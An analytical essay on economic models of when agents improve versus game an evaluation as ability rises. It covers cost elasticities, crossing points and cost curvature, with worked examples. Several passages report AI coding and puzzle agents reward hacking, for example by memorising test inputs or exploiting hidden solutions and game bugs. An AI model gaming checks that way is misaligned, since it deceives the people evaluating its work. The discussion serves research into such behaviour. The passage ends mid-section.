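# Gaming or improving as ability rises: how cost assumptions decide between a sharp switch and a gradual mix

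## The choice between improving and gaming

Gaming an evaluation means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. A student games an exam by cheating, a firm games its targets by massaging the accounts, and an AI system games a test by exploiting a flaw in the program that grades it. The alternative is to improve the quality itself. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how an agent, meaning any person, organisation or machine that chooses its actions to gain a payoff, divides its effort between the two. Greater ability tends to make both easier, since a stronger student learns faster and probably cheats more skilfully too. It is therefore not obvious whether stronger agents should game more than weaker ones, or whether any change should be gradual or sudden. The answer depends on assumptions about costs and rewards that are easy to make without noticing.

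*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) introduces its model of effort with a student who can study for an exam or cheat in it. The score is the exam mark, which is all the examiner sees. True quality is what the examiner wants the mark to measure, here the student's command of the material. Improvement is effort that raises the score by raising true quality, such as studying. Gaming is effort that raises the score without changing true quality, such as copying answers. Ability, written *a*, is a number that is higher for students who can do more with the same effort.

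Some real activities combine improving and gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who sorts test preparation into seven kinds, with working harder near one end, cheating at the other, and coaching somewhere between. An hour of coaching might raise a student's mark by ten points but add only four points' worth of knowledge. One can count that as four points of improvement and six of gaming, but the split is artificial because the student cannot get one part without the other. The two-activity model fits best where the agent can do either activity alone.

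### Where the models come from

One line of work began in the economics of employment contracts, where *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that when a job has several parts, incentive pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Its leading example was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out. A footnote reports a case of gaming in the sense used above, rather than neglect. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

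The other line is strategic classification, the study of people who respond to a published decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may then change his own features, at a cost both players know. In the paper's example, a school notices that the number of books in a household is a good predictor of a child's success. If the school admits on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

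Contestant's payoff is +1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if Jury rejects him, minus the cost of whatever he changed. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so he changes his features only if he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Suppose a book costs 0.03 in these units and the school requires 100. A household with 50 books buys the other 50 for 1.5, but a household with 20 would need 80 more at a cost of 2.4, so it buys none.

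Contestant can only game, since nothing he does changes whether he deserves acceptance. (Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for methods within the rules, while here it also includes cheating.) The cost of a change depends on where a household starts and where it ends up, with no separate number for how good the parents are at getting books.

Later work dropped the first restriction more readily than the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan objected that some of the effort people make in response to a rule is self-improvement, which the evaluator would like to encourage. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) gives a loan applicant both options. Shifting spending between credit cards raises only her apparent creditworthiness, which is what the bank sees, while a money-management course can also raise her actual creditworthiness.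 In the linear version of the model, though, the cost of moving each feature is the same for every applicant. That suits a bank deciding what rule to publish, but it leaves open what a more capable applicant would do. Some recent models also relax the assumption of a fixed split between the two kinds of effort. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), for instance, allows both manipulation and improvement without specifying in advance which features count as which.

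### The agent's problem

Write *i* for improvement and *g* for gaming, and measure both in score points, so that *i* = 3 means enough study to add three points to the mark. The mark rises by *i* + *g*. True quality rises by *i* alone. The student chooses *i* and *g*, neither of them below zero, to make the following as large as possible:

*R*(*i* + *g*) − *C*(*i*, *g*; *a*)

*R* is the reward for the gain in score, and *C* is the cost of the effort to a student of ability *a*. The reward depends only on the total gain, because a copied point raises the grade as much as an earned one.

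If effort is measured in points instead of hours, ability affects only the cost per point. A student who gains four points from an hour of study needs a quarter of the time per point that a student who gains one does. Models of such problems usually have the agent maximise reward minus cost. In a textbook version of the multitask model in Rasmusen's *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005), a worker maximises pay minus the sum of the squares of two efforts. Kleinberg and Raghavan instead give their agent a fixed budget of effort, and note that a constant cost per unit of effort leads to the same behaviour if the budget is chosen suitably.

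In the running example, the unit costs depend on ability, *a*. The unit cost of improvement is 4/*a* and the unit cost of gaming is 16/*a*². In the simplest case, the total cost is linear, *C* = (4/*a*)*i* + (16/*a*²)*g*, and the unit cost of an activity is the cost of gaining one score point through it. The last column gives the relative cost of gaming, *r*, the unit cost of gaming divided by the unit cost of improvement.

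| Ability *a* | Unit cost of improvement | Unit cost of gaming | Relative cost of gaming *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each doubling of ability halves the cost of gaining a point by studying and quarters the cost of gaining one by cheating. The two costs are equal at *a* = 4, the crossing point, written *a*\*. Cheating costs less per point than studying only above *a*\*.

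These numbers are meant to keep the arithmetic easy and come from no published model. The assumption that ability lowers the cost of gaming faster than the cost of improvement is also open to dispute. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes for part of its analysis that manipulation has the same cost and effect for qualified and unqualified people, whereas improvement does more for the qualified. Its example is a generative AI tool that solves basic homework equally well for everyone, while an hour of real preparation helps the stronger student more. If ability works like that, gaming becomes more costly relative to improvement as ability rises, and the last column of the table would rise instead of fall.

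### Four responses to rising ability

The next step, which economists call comparative statics, is to solve the problem again with one parameter changed and compare the two solutions. A teaching text from DePauw University, *Comparative Statics*, illustrates it with a patient whose doctor allows him five cigars and brandies in total. Given his tastes, he takes one brandy and four cigars. When the doctor raises the limit to six, he takes 1.25 brandies and 4.75 cigars. The method is called "statics" because it compares the two solutions and ignores the path between them. Applied to ability, it compares a student at *a* = 2 with the same student, or an otherwise identical one, at *a* = 4. It does not cover how the student discovers that cheating has become worthwhile, or how long that takes.

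The gaming share is the fraction of the score gain that comes from gaming. It can respond to rising ability in four ways. It can stay constant. It can change continuously while the student both games and improves, which is a gradual mix. It can stay at zero up to some level of ability and then grow, which is an onset followed by growth. Or it can jump from zero to one at a single level of ability, which is a switch from all improvement to all gaming.

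Nearly the same numbers can produce all four outcomes. Suppose the student wants exactly one more point and can get it by combining fractions of improving and gaming. The table gives the gaming share under four cost functions.

| Cost of effort | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 4 | *a* = 8 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4*i*²/*a* + 16*g*²/*a* | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | No change |
| 4*i*²/*a* + 16*g*²/*a*² | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | Gradual mix |
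| 4*i*²/*a* + 16*g*/*a*² | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% | Onset, then growth |
| 4*i*/*a* + 16*g*/*a*² | 0% | 0% | any | 100% | Switch |

In the top row, both unit costs fall in the same proportion, so *r* stays at 4 and the mix does not change. The other three rows use the unit costs of the running example and have the same crossing at *a* = 4.

When an activity has a squared cost, each additional fraction of a point costs more than the last. If studying and cheating both have squared costs, the student does some of each, balancing them so that their marginal costs are equal. At *a* = 2, the marginal cost per point is 4*i* for studying and 8*g* for cheating. These are equal when *i* is twice *g*, so the gaming share is one third.

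In the onset row, only studying has a rising cost. When a student of ability *a* = 2 earns the whole point by studying, the last fraction of it costs 4 per point, the same as the flat cost of cheating. Cheating therefore begins just above *a* = 2, which is half the ability at which the unit costs cross.

In the bottom row, neither activity becomes more costly as the student does more of it, so the student uses only the one that costs less. At *a* = 3.9 the point costs 1.03 by studying and 1.05 by cheating, so the student only studies. At *a* = 4.1 it costs 0.98 by studying and 0.95 by cheating, so the student only cheats. Over the same interval, the gaming share in the gradual row rises only from 49.4 to 50.6 per cent.

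### Why a crossing does not settle the matter

A crossing point thus shows only which activity has the lower unit cost on each side of it, not whether the switch between them is sharp or gradual. General theorems about direction do not settle that question either. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the solutions of an optimisation problem to move in one direction as a parameter changes, but a gaming share that rises gradually and one that jumps from zero to 100 per cent both move in one direction.

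The shape matters for extrapolation. An examiner who had tested only students with abilities of 1 and 2 would find no cheating in either of the last two rows of the table, so she could not tell the two cases apart, or tell either from a student who never cheats at any ability. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, raise a version of this problem for AI agents. They treat capability as a budget of effort and conjecture that below some threshold the agent puts all its effort into producing output, while above it the agent puts some into making its output harder to evaluate. They reason that the first units of productive effort are so valuable that an agent with a small budget should put all of it into output. As the budget grows, diminishing returns make manipulation the better use of the next unit. They give only a partial argument, since a proof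 would need a condition they have not verified in general. Even if the conjecture holds, it establishes only where manipulation begins. Manipulation might then grow slowly from zero or start with a jump.

To get from a set of cost assumptions to one of the four responses, it helps to ask the following questions in order.

1. Where do the unit costs cross, if they cross at all? If ability cheapens both activities in the same proportion, *r* never moves and the costs give no reason for the mix to change.

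2. Do the activities mix? If the next point always costs the same as the last, the agent uses only the cheaper activity and a crossing produces a switch. If further effort on one activity gets steadily dearer, the agent has a reason to spread effort over both.

3. Is anything lumpy? A pass mark, a fixed cost of learning how to cheat, or a choice that allows only one activity can produce jumps or move the decisive point. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model manipulation never costs more than improvement, yet some people still improve, because improvement has the better chance of carrying them over the threshold. When improvement is affordable, those just short of the threshold manipulate and those further back do the real work. Their costs are per attempt, though, and an attempt at improvement tends to move the score further, so the cheaper attempt need not give the cheaper point.

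4. Does improvement pay more than once? Knowledge can still be there for the next exam, while a copied answer is usually good for one. That can keep improvement worthwhile well after gaming has become cheaper per point. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), where agents gain promotion or suffer relegation through a series of levels, one experiment varies the cost of gaming while the cost of improvement stays at 1. The system fails to bring about any improvement only when gaming costs less than 0.28, far below the point at which the two unit costs are equal.

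## Step one: find where the two costs cross

Suppose that studying costs a student 4/*a* per score point and cheating costs 16/*a*, where *a* is ability. Cheating then costs four times as much as studying at every ability, so the costs give the student no more reason to cheat at *a* = 100 than at *a* = 1. Both costs fall as ability rises, and the gap between them shrinks from 12 at *a* = 1 to 0.12 at *a* = 100, so the two curves seem to merge on an ordinary graph.

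The relative cost of gaming, *r*, changes only if one cost falls by a larger percentage than the other. Two cost curves can therefore both fall without crossing, although people often assume they must cross somewhere. Gaming gets easier for this student as he becomes more capable, but that alone doesn't tell us how he will mix studying and cheating. Plotting costs on a logarithmic axis helps avoid the mistake, because two costs that fall in proportion then stay the same distance apart.

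Proportional costs keep the mix fixed only if, as the student does more of each activity, the two costs also rise at the same rate. With the squared costs 4*i*²/*a* + 16*g*²/*a*, the gaming share stayed at 20 per cent at every ability, and it would stay there regardless of how many points the student wanted.

If cheating instead has a flat cost per point, the total cost is 4*i*²/*a* + 16*g*/*a*. The marginal cost of studying reaches that of cheating at two points, whatever the student's ability, so he studies for the first two points and copies any beyond them. Higher ability lowers both costs, so he wants more points. If the next point is worth 16/(1 + *x*) to a student who has already gained *x*, he wants two points at *a* = 3, four at *a* = 5 and eight at *a* = 9. His gaming share rises from zero to 50 and then 75 per cent, although the ratio of the two cost parameters stays at 4.

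The capability threshold that Wang and Huang conjecture similarly comes from diminishing returns to productive effort. They also let the payoff from manipulation grow with the agent's capability, but no unit cost has to change. Such a threshold can exist even if *r* stays constant, so looking for where the costs cross will not find it.

### The crossing formula

The ability elasticity of a cost is the percentage by which it falls when ability rises by one per cent. In the running example it is 1 for studying and 2 for cheating, so a one per cent rise in ability lowers the cost of a studied point by about one per cent and the cost of a copied point by about two per cent, and *r* falls by about one per cent. In general, the percentage fall in *r* is the gaming elasticity minus the improvement elasticity.

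Write the unit cost of improvement as k_I/*a*ˢ and the unit cost of gaming as k_G/*a*ᵗ. Here k_I and k_G are the costs at an ability of 1, and *s* and *t* are the two elasticities. Dividing one cost by the other gives

*r* = (k_G/k_I) × *a*^(*s* − *t*)

At the crossing point *r* = 1, and solving for ability gives

*a*\* = (k_G/k_I)^(1/(*t* − *s*))

With k_I = 4, k_G = 16, *s* = 1 and *t* = 2, this is 16/4 raised to the power 1, which is 4, as before.

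The exponent makes the crossing point very sensitive when the two elasticities are close. The table varies only the gaming elasticity in the running example.

| Gaming elasticity *t* | Crossing point *a*\* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 16 |
| 1.25 | 256 |
| 1.1 | 1,048,576 |

Someone who knows only that gaming costs fall "somewhat faster" therefore knows which way *r* moves but almost nothing about where it reaches 1. Measurement error also makes the crossing uncertain, though to a lesser degree. An examiner who finds *r* = 4 at *a* = 1 and *r* = 2 at *a* = 2 can extend the trend to predict a crossing at *a* = 4. If she had measured 2.2 instead of 2, she would have predicted a crossing at about 5. Both predictions also assume, for convenience, that the elasticities stay constant beyond the range she has tested.

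The elasticities depend on the scale of ability too. Suppose a second examiner uses the square of the first examiner's ability number. She will write the same costs as 4 divided by the square root of ability and 16 divided by ability. This halves both elasticities and moves the crossing to 16, but the same student is at the crossing. Changing the scale cannot change which elasticity is larger, as long as higher numbers still mean greater ability.

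If *t* = *s*, the two costs never cross, because *r* equals k_G/k_I at every ability. Whichever activity has the lower cost for one student has the lower cost for all of them.

If *t* is below *s*, *r* rises with ability, so higher ability favours improvement. The costs may still cross, but in the other direction. If we swap the costs in the running example, studying costs 16/*a*² and cheating costs 4/*a*. They are still equal at *a* = 4, but now cheating is cheaper for students below 4. If studying instead costs 4/*a*² and cheating costs 16/*a*, cheating costs more at an ability of 1, and its cost falls more slowly as ability rises. The formula then gives a crossing at 0.25. If the weakest student in the school has an ability of 1, every student is above the crossing and studying is cheaper for all of them.

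### Where ability enters the model

So far, higher ability has directly lowered the cost of a point. A modeller might instead assume that a more able student gets more done in an hour. The two descriptions are equivalent when costs are linear.

Equal gains in productivity do not produce equal falls in cost when the two cost functions have different curvature. Suppose the cost of studying grows with the square of the hours, perhaps because the student gets tired, while the cost of cheating grows in proportion to the hours. A student who becomes twice as fast at both needs half the hours for any given number of points. The cost of earning those points falls to a quarter if they come from studying and to a half if they come from cheating, so the elasticities are 2 and 1. A modeller who switches between assuming equal gains in productivity and assuming equal falls in cost therefore has to convert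 the elasticities.

Ability could also mean a larger effort budget. A student with a larger budget can gain more points, but the unit costs stay the same, so *r* doesn't change. The same is true if ability lowers a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to learn how to cheat at all, because each further point takes as much effort as before. Either change can still affect what the student does, but neither makes the unit costs cross.

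The form of the effort cost matters even when there is only one activity. Martinez-Gorricho and Villalba (2021), in *Incentives, ability and disutility of effort*, ask whether an employer who pays workers a fixed sum plus a share of output should give an abler worker a larger share. An abler worker needs less incentive to reach any given level of effort, which favors a smaller share. But the employer also wants more effort from him, and each further unit of effort is harder for him than the last, which favors a larger share.

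Earlier work had mostly found that the abler worker gets the larger share. Martinez-Gorricho and Villalba show that this result depends on how ability enters the cost of effort. Let *e* be effort and *c* a number that is lower for abler workers. In the standard model, the cost is *ce*²/2, so ability scales the whole cost. In one of their alternatives, the cost is *ce* + *e*³/3, so ability lowers only the first term. Both functions fit the assumption that abler workers have lower total and marginal costs.

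Their equations give opposite results for the two cost functions. One of their examples uses values of risk aversion and output variance whose product is 0.2. With those values, when a worker's *c* falls from 0.74 to 0.5, his share of output under the best contract rises from 87 to 91 per cent with the standard cost function and falls from 87 to 82 per cent with the alternative. They also give an exponential cost function under which the share does not depend on ability.

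Their worker has no way to game, so none of this bears directly on *r*. But under the alternative cost function, part of the marginal cost of effort stays the same however able the worker becomes, and that matters for gaming.

### Costs that ability does not lower

A risk of punishment can add a similar term to the cost of gaming. Suppose the examiner detects one copied point in twenty and imposes a penalty of 3 for each one detected, so the expected penalty is 0.15 per copied point. If a more skilful cheat is no less likely to be caught, the unit cost of gaming in the running example becomes 16/*a*² + 0.15, which never falls below 0.15. The unit cost of studying is still 4/*a*, which falls towards zero as ability rises.

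| Ability *a* | Unit cost of improvement | Unit cost of gaming, penalty 0.15 | *r*, penalty 0.15 | *r*, penalty 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.15 | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 2.13 |

With a penalty of 0.15, the costs cross twice. Gaming has the lower cost when 16/*a*² + 0.15 < 4/*a*. Multiplying by *a*² gives 0.15*a*² − 4*a* + 16 < 0, which holds between about *a* = 4.9 and *a* = 21.8. Students below that range find cheating too difficult. Students above it can cheat with almost no effort, but studying is so easy for them that its cost is lower than the cost of cheating once the risk of being caught is included.

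To deter every student, the penalty must exceed the most that any student would save by cheating if there were no penalty. The saving per point is 4/*a* − 16/*a*², which is zero at *a* = 4, rises to a maximum of 0.25 at *a* = 8, and then shrinks because both costs approach zero. A penalty of exactly 0.25 makes the two cost curves touch at *a* = 8 without crossing. With any higher penalty, studying has the lower cost at every ability.

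The elasticity of gaming is no longer constant in this example. The part of the cost that falls still has an elasticity of 2, but its share of the total shrinks as ability rises. At *a* = 8 the elasticity of the whole cost is 1.25, still above studying's elasticity of 1, so *r* is falling. By *a* = 16 it is about 0.59 and *r* is rising. *r* is lowest at *a* = 10.3, where the falling part equals the penalty of 0.15. An examiner who had tested students with abilities of 2, 4 and 8 would see *r* fall each time and probably predict an even greater advantage for cheating at 32, where studying in fact has the lower cost.

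Small penalties barely move the lower crossing, but they still create an upper one. With an expected penalty of 0.01 per point, gaming costs less than improving between about *a* = 4.04 and *a* = 396. The upper crossing matters in practice only if agents that able exist.

The result also requires that the cost of improving have no floor of its own. If every point gained by studying takes some minimum time that no amount of talent can save, then at very high abilities the comparison is between the two floors. Adding 0.15 to both costs, for example, leaves the single crossing at 4 because the additions cancel. A higher floor for studying than for cheating would keep the cost of cheating below that of studying for all of the most able students.

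The weakest assumption here is probably that ability doesn't reduce the penalty. Abler students may well be harder to catch. If the expected penalty falls in proportion to ability, say as 1/*a*, the cost of gaming is 16/*a*² + 1/*a*. The upper crossing then disappears, and gaming costs less than studying for everyone above *a* = 5.3. If the expected penalty falls more slowly than the cost of studying, studying still costs less above some ability. Abler students may also have more to lose from a scandal, in which case the penalty rises with ability and the upper crossing occurs at a lower ability.

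### What published models assume

Most models of gaming and improvement have no such crossing, because they address how an evaluator should set the rules and don't need to vary ability. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the prevalence of gaming to its "much lower cost" and examines whether subsidizing improvement could change people's choices. It proves that, with linear costs, a person puts all effort into whichever action raises the score most per unit of cost. In its numerical example, which uses credit score data, improvement and gaming raise the score equally, so people game unless there is a subsidy.

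The example has two groups with different costs. Per unit of score, improvement costs 8 and gaming 4 in one group, and 10 and 5 in the other. If we interpret this as a difference in ability, ability changes both costs by the same proportion, so *r* is 0.5 in both groups. Ability then affects how many people game. Passing is worth 1 and the score runs from 0 to 1, so members of the low-cost group will game to reach the pass mark if they are up to 0.25 below it, and members of the high-cost group if they are up to 0.20 below. No one in either group chooses to improve.

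A subsidy can raise *r* to 1 without any change in ability. It has to lower the cost of improvement from 8 to 4 for one group and from 10 to 5 for the other. The two costs are then equal, and Jin and colleagues assume that people choose improvement in that case.

Their general definition of a cost disadvantage is looser than this example because it lets the two costs differ by different percentages. It still requires that the group with higher costs never need a smaller subsidy than the other group. This excludes the pattern in the running example, where a student with an ability of 2 needs no subsidy to prefer studying, while a student with an ability of 8, for whom both costs are lower, needs a subsidy of 0.25 per point.

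In the linear model of Ahmadi and colleagues, applicants share the same costs and differ only in where they start. Each applicant who needs to raise her score looks for the feature with the most "bang per buck", meaning the weight the bank gives it divided by the cost of raising it. Since the weights and costs are the same for everyone, they all choose the same feature. If that feature reflects real improvement, the bank can simply apply the true standard for creditworthiness. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore concentrate on the case where the best feature is a gaming feature.

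Neither assumption can produce a crossing. If gaming costs less than improving at every ability, *r* can vary but never reaches 1. If all agents have the same costs, *r* can have any value, but it is the same for everyone. Using either model to study rising ability requires an added assumption about how ability changes the costs, and the result then depends on that assumption. Ahmadi and colleagues have a second, more general model in which each applicant has her own list of actions and costs. It could include one person for whom gaming costs less and another for whom improving costs less, but it doesn't link those costs to ability.

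Alhanouti and Naghizadeh derive a starting score at which people switch between manipulation and improvement, which they call the flip decision feature. If manipulation costs 0.2 and improvement costs 0.5, people switch at the score where improvement raises the probability of acceptance by exactly 0.3 more than manipulation does. Two people with identical costs can be on opposite sides of that point because one started closer to the threshold. The point can be read as a crossing in ability only if there is reason to think that ability determines the starting score and doesn't affect the costs.

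### Does ability cheapen gaming faster?

The running example assumes that it does. One reason to believe this is that some kinds of gaming take expertise that weak agents lack. To exploit a flaw in a grading program, an agent first has to find it. A novice programmer might search for a week without success, while an expert notices it in minutes. But the novice can usually make some honest progress on the task itself. The cost of gaming would then start out very high and fall steeply as ability rises.

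Improvement may also involve work that greater ability can't speed up. A clinical trial takes months or years whoever runs it, but a skilled statistician could manipulate the results in an afternoon. More capable agents may also be harder to assess. Wang and Huang assume that an evaluation covers no more of an agent's work, and possibly less, as the agent becomes more capable. They argue that capable agents produce longer and more intricate outputs, so a score of fixed size conveys less about them. They describe this assumption as plausible but not undeniable. It holds the evaluation fixed, and an evaluator whose own tools improved at the same pace might still cover as much of the agent's work.

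But much gaming takes hardly any skill. With the homework tool in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's example, ability makes honest study easier but does little to make gaming easier, so *t* is below *s*. Some people may also be good at gaming in particular, which a single number for ability can't capture.

Experiments on AI systems give some support to the second view. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The researchers measured gaming as the difference between the pass rates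 on the two sets.

Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models tended to have a smaller gap, though even the strongest still had one. Because the visible scores are so similar, comparing the gaps is close to comparing how different agents produce the same score, which is what a gaming share describes. On that reading, ability lowered the cost of real improvement at least as fast as the cost of gaming.

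The measure has a serious weakness. It counts a program as gamed if its features work separately but fail together, and an honest but weak programmer will often write such a program. Some cases are clearly gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had just memorised the test inputs. But the gap may shrink with ability partly because more able models have fewer honest failures. Zhao and colleagues also measured ability by a model's score on a general knowledge test, which they call a coarse proxy.

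The result is some evidence against the assumption that gaming costs fall faster, but it does not measure either cost.

Varying task difficulty tests the relative-cost logic more cleanly, because it can change one cost without changing the other. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment with three puzzle games, Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle, in which agents could cheat by using a hidden solution or a bug in the game's logic. The experimenters made honest play harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses or adding more disks, and ran five models ten times at each step. For most of the models and games, cheating became more common as difficulty increased. In the formula, a harder task means a higher k_I. If k_I rises from 4 to 8 while the cost of gaming stays the same, the crossing point falls from 4 to 2. For an agent with an ability of 3, the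 option with the lower cost then changes from improvement to gaming.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with program size. Among the runs with the largest gaps (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Features can interact in many more ways in a larger program, so the difficulty of building it properly grows faster than the difficulty of passing separate tests for each feature.

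Difficulty and ability are easy to confuse in practice because people tend to give harder tasks to more able agents. Suppose tasks get harder just fast enough to keep the cost of an honest point at 4, whatever the agent's ability. The improvement elasticity on the tasks the agent receives is then zero. If gaming still costs 16/*a*², it costs less than an honest point above *a* = 2, half the ability at which the costs would cross on a fixed set of tasks. If the harder tasks are also harder to game, the costs cross at a higher ability or not at all.

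## Step two: check whether the two activities mix

The student in the running example shifts gradually if he gains something by combining studying and cheating. Otherwise, he switches at the crossing.

### Why a jump requires a tie

Suppose the student needs one more point, and his best plan jumps at *a* = 4 from getting all of it by studying to getting all of it by copying. Studying costs less just below 4, and copying costs less just above it. Both costs change continuously with ability, so the two plans must cost the same at exactly 4. At any jump of this kind, the agent has two equally costly best plans some distance apart.

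If an agent has exactly one best plan at every ability, that plan therefore cannot jump as his ability rises, though it may change quickly. This is a case of the maximum theorem, which requires a payoff that changes continuously with both the plan and the agent's ability, and some limit on how large a plan can be.

Strictly convex costs help rule out ties for the best plan. A cost function is strictly convex if a plan halfway between two different plans always costs less than the average of the two. For example, the squared costs 4*i*²/*a* + 16*g*²/*a*² equal *i*² + *g*² at *a* = 4. Studying for the whole point costs 1, and so does copying it, but half a point of each costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so neither extreme is the best plan. With linear costs, the total at *a* = 4 is *i* + *g*, so half a point of each also costs 1. No plan beats the two extremes, and the student can jump from one to the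 other.

One curved cost is enough to prevent a jump. When studying had a squared cost and cheating a flat one, the student still had a single lowest-cost way to gain his point at every ability, so cheating grew gradually from zero at *a* = 2.

The argument also depends on the reward. If each extra point is worth no more than the last, a plan halfway between two others earns at least the average of their rewards, so the saving in cost makes it the better plan. A pass mark breaks this condition, because a plan halfway between passing and failing may still fail. A smooth reward can also break the argument if, over some range, the value of an extra point rises faster than its cost. The student's total might then jump. With the squared costs above, the gaming share would not, because the lowest-cost split is the same however many points he wants.

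### How fast the mix changes

Once a jump is ruled out, the speed at which the mix changes still depends on how steeply the cost of each activity rises as the agent does more of it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) analyses a family of cost functions in which a single number, the curvature *p*, controls that steepness.

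The agents fall short of a threshold and look for the lowest-cost way to reach it, and each can put effort into several features. A feature's contribution is how much a unit of effort on it raises the score, including any effect through other features, as when a better diet lowers cholesterol. The total cost is the *p*-th root of a sum in which each feature adds its cost parameter multiplied by the *p*-th power of the effort on it.

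Efthymiou and colleagues find, as Jin and colleagues do, that when costs are linear (*p* = 1), the agent can do no better than put all its effort into the feature with the highest ratio of contribution to cost. When *p* is above 1, the agent puts some effort into every feature that contributes anything. The effort on each feature is proportional to its ratio of contribution to cost, raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1).

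In an example using numbers from their medical case study, a doctor scores patients on blood pressure alone. A unit of effort spent on lowering blood pressure directly, for instance with medication, adds 1 to the score. A unit spent on smoking adds 0.86, on diet 0.84, on exercise 0.82 and on alcohol 0.62. If all five have the same cost and costs are linear, the patient relies on medication alone. The formula gives medication 24 per cent of his effort when *p* = 2 and 65 per cent when *p* = 1.1.

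Medication lowers the risk of heart disease, so it is not gaming. The paper distinguishes between features the evaluator would like people to change and features she would rather they left alone. But the formula applies to any set of activities, including studying and cheating.

To turn it into a gaming share, write c_I and c_G for the unit costs of improvement and gaming at a given ability. The student wants to gain a fixed number of points as cheaply as possible, so he minimises c_I*i*^*p* + c_G*g*^*p*. (Leaving out the root does not change which split is cheapest.) At the best split, the next fraction of a point costs the same either way:

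c_I*i*^(*p* − 1) = c_G*g*^(*p* − 1)

Rearranging gives *i*/*g* = *r*^(1/(*p* − 1)), where *r* = c_G/c_I. The gaming share is *g*/(*i* + *g*), so

gaming share = 1/(1 + *r*^(1/(*p* − 1)))

Ability plays no part in the paper's formula. Letting *r* fall as 4/*a*, as in the running example, gives the following shares.

| Curvature *p* | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 4 | *a* = 8 | *a* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
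| 3 | 33% | 41% | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 1.1 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.999% |

All four rows change continuously and pass through 50 per cent at the crossing. But in the bottom row, a student with an ability of 2 gets about one point in a thousand by copying, and a student with an ability of 8 earns about one in a thousand honestly. An examiner who tested only those two students would reasonably call the change a switch.

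The speed of the change depends on *t* and *s*, the ability elasticities of gaming and improvement. Differentiating the gaming share with respect to the logarithm of ability gives

share × (1 − share) × (*t* − *s*)/(*p* − 1)

The slope is steepest at the crossing, where the gaming share is one half and the slope is (*t* − *s*)/(4(*p* − 1)). In the running example, *t* − *s* = 1. With *p* = 2 the slope at the crossing is 0.25, so a one per cent rise in ability there raises the gaming share by a quarter of a percentage point. With *p* = 1.1, the same rise in ability raises the share by 2.5 points.

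Another measure of the speed is how much ability must grow to take the gaming share from 10 to 90 per cent. It must grow by a factor of 81 raised to the power (*p* − 1)/(*t* − *s*). In the running example, with *p* = 2, that is 81-fold growth, from 0.44 to 36. With *p* = 1.1 it is only 55 per cent, from 3.2 to 5.0, and with *p* = 1.01 it is less than 5 per cent. The difference between a gradual mix and a switch is therefore a matter of degree, and a cost function that is only slightly curved behaves for most purposes like a linear one.

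Curvature and elasticity enter these formulas only through the ratio (*t* − *s*)/(*p* − 1). Costs with *p* = 2 and elasticities that differ by 10 produce the same curve as costs with *p* = 1.1 and elasticities that differ by 1, if the crossing is in the same place. An examiner who sees cheating rise steeply with ability therefore can't tell whether the costs are nearly linear or whether ability greatly lowers the cost of cheating. She could find out by changing the relative cost by a known amount while holding ability fixed. If she doubles the cost of cheating for a student at the crossing, his gaming share falls to 33 per cent with *p* = 2 and to 0.1 per cent with *p* = 1.1.

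These cost functions implausibly imply that when *p* is above 1, the first tiny amount of cheating takes almost no effort, so even the weakest student cheats a little. If the first copied answer instead takes some real effort, weak students may not cheat at all. Suppose cheating costs 16(*g* + *g*²)/*a*² and studying still costs 4*i*²/*a*. A student who wants one point then doesn't game at all up to *a* = 2. Above that, the gaming share rises gradually from zero as (*a* − 2)/(*a* + 4), reaching 25 per cent at *a* = 4 and 50 per cent at *a* = 8.

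### Why a convex cost is not enough

Convex costs, where effort gets more tiring as the agent does more of it, do not guarantee that the agent will mix the two activities. It also matters whether doing more of one activity makes only that activity more costly or makes both more costly.

Suppose each point takes 4/*a* hours of studying or 16/*a*² hours of cheating, and the cost of the work is half the square of the total hours:

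*C* = ½(4*i*/*a* + 16*g*/*a*²)²

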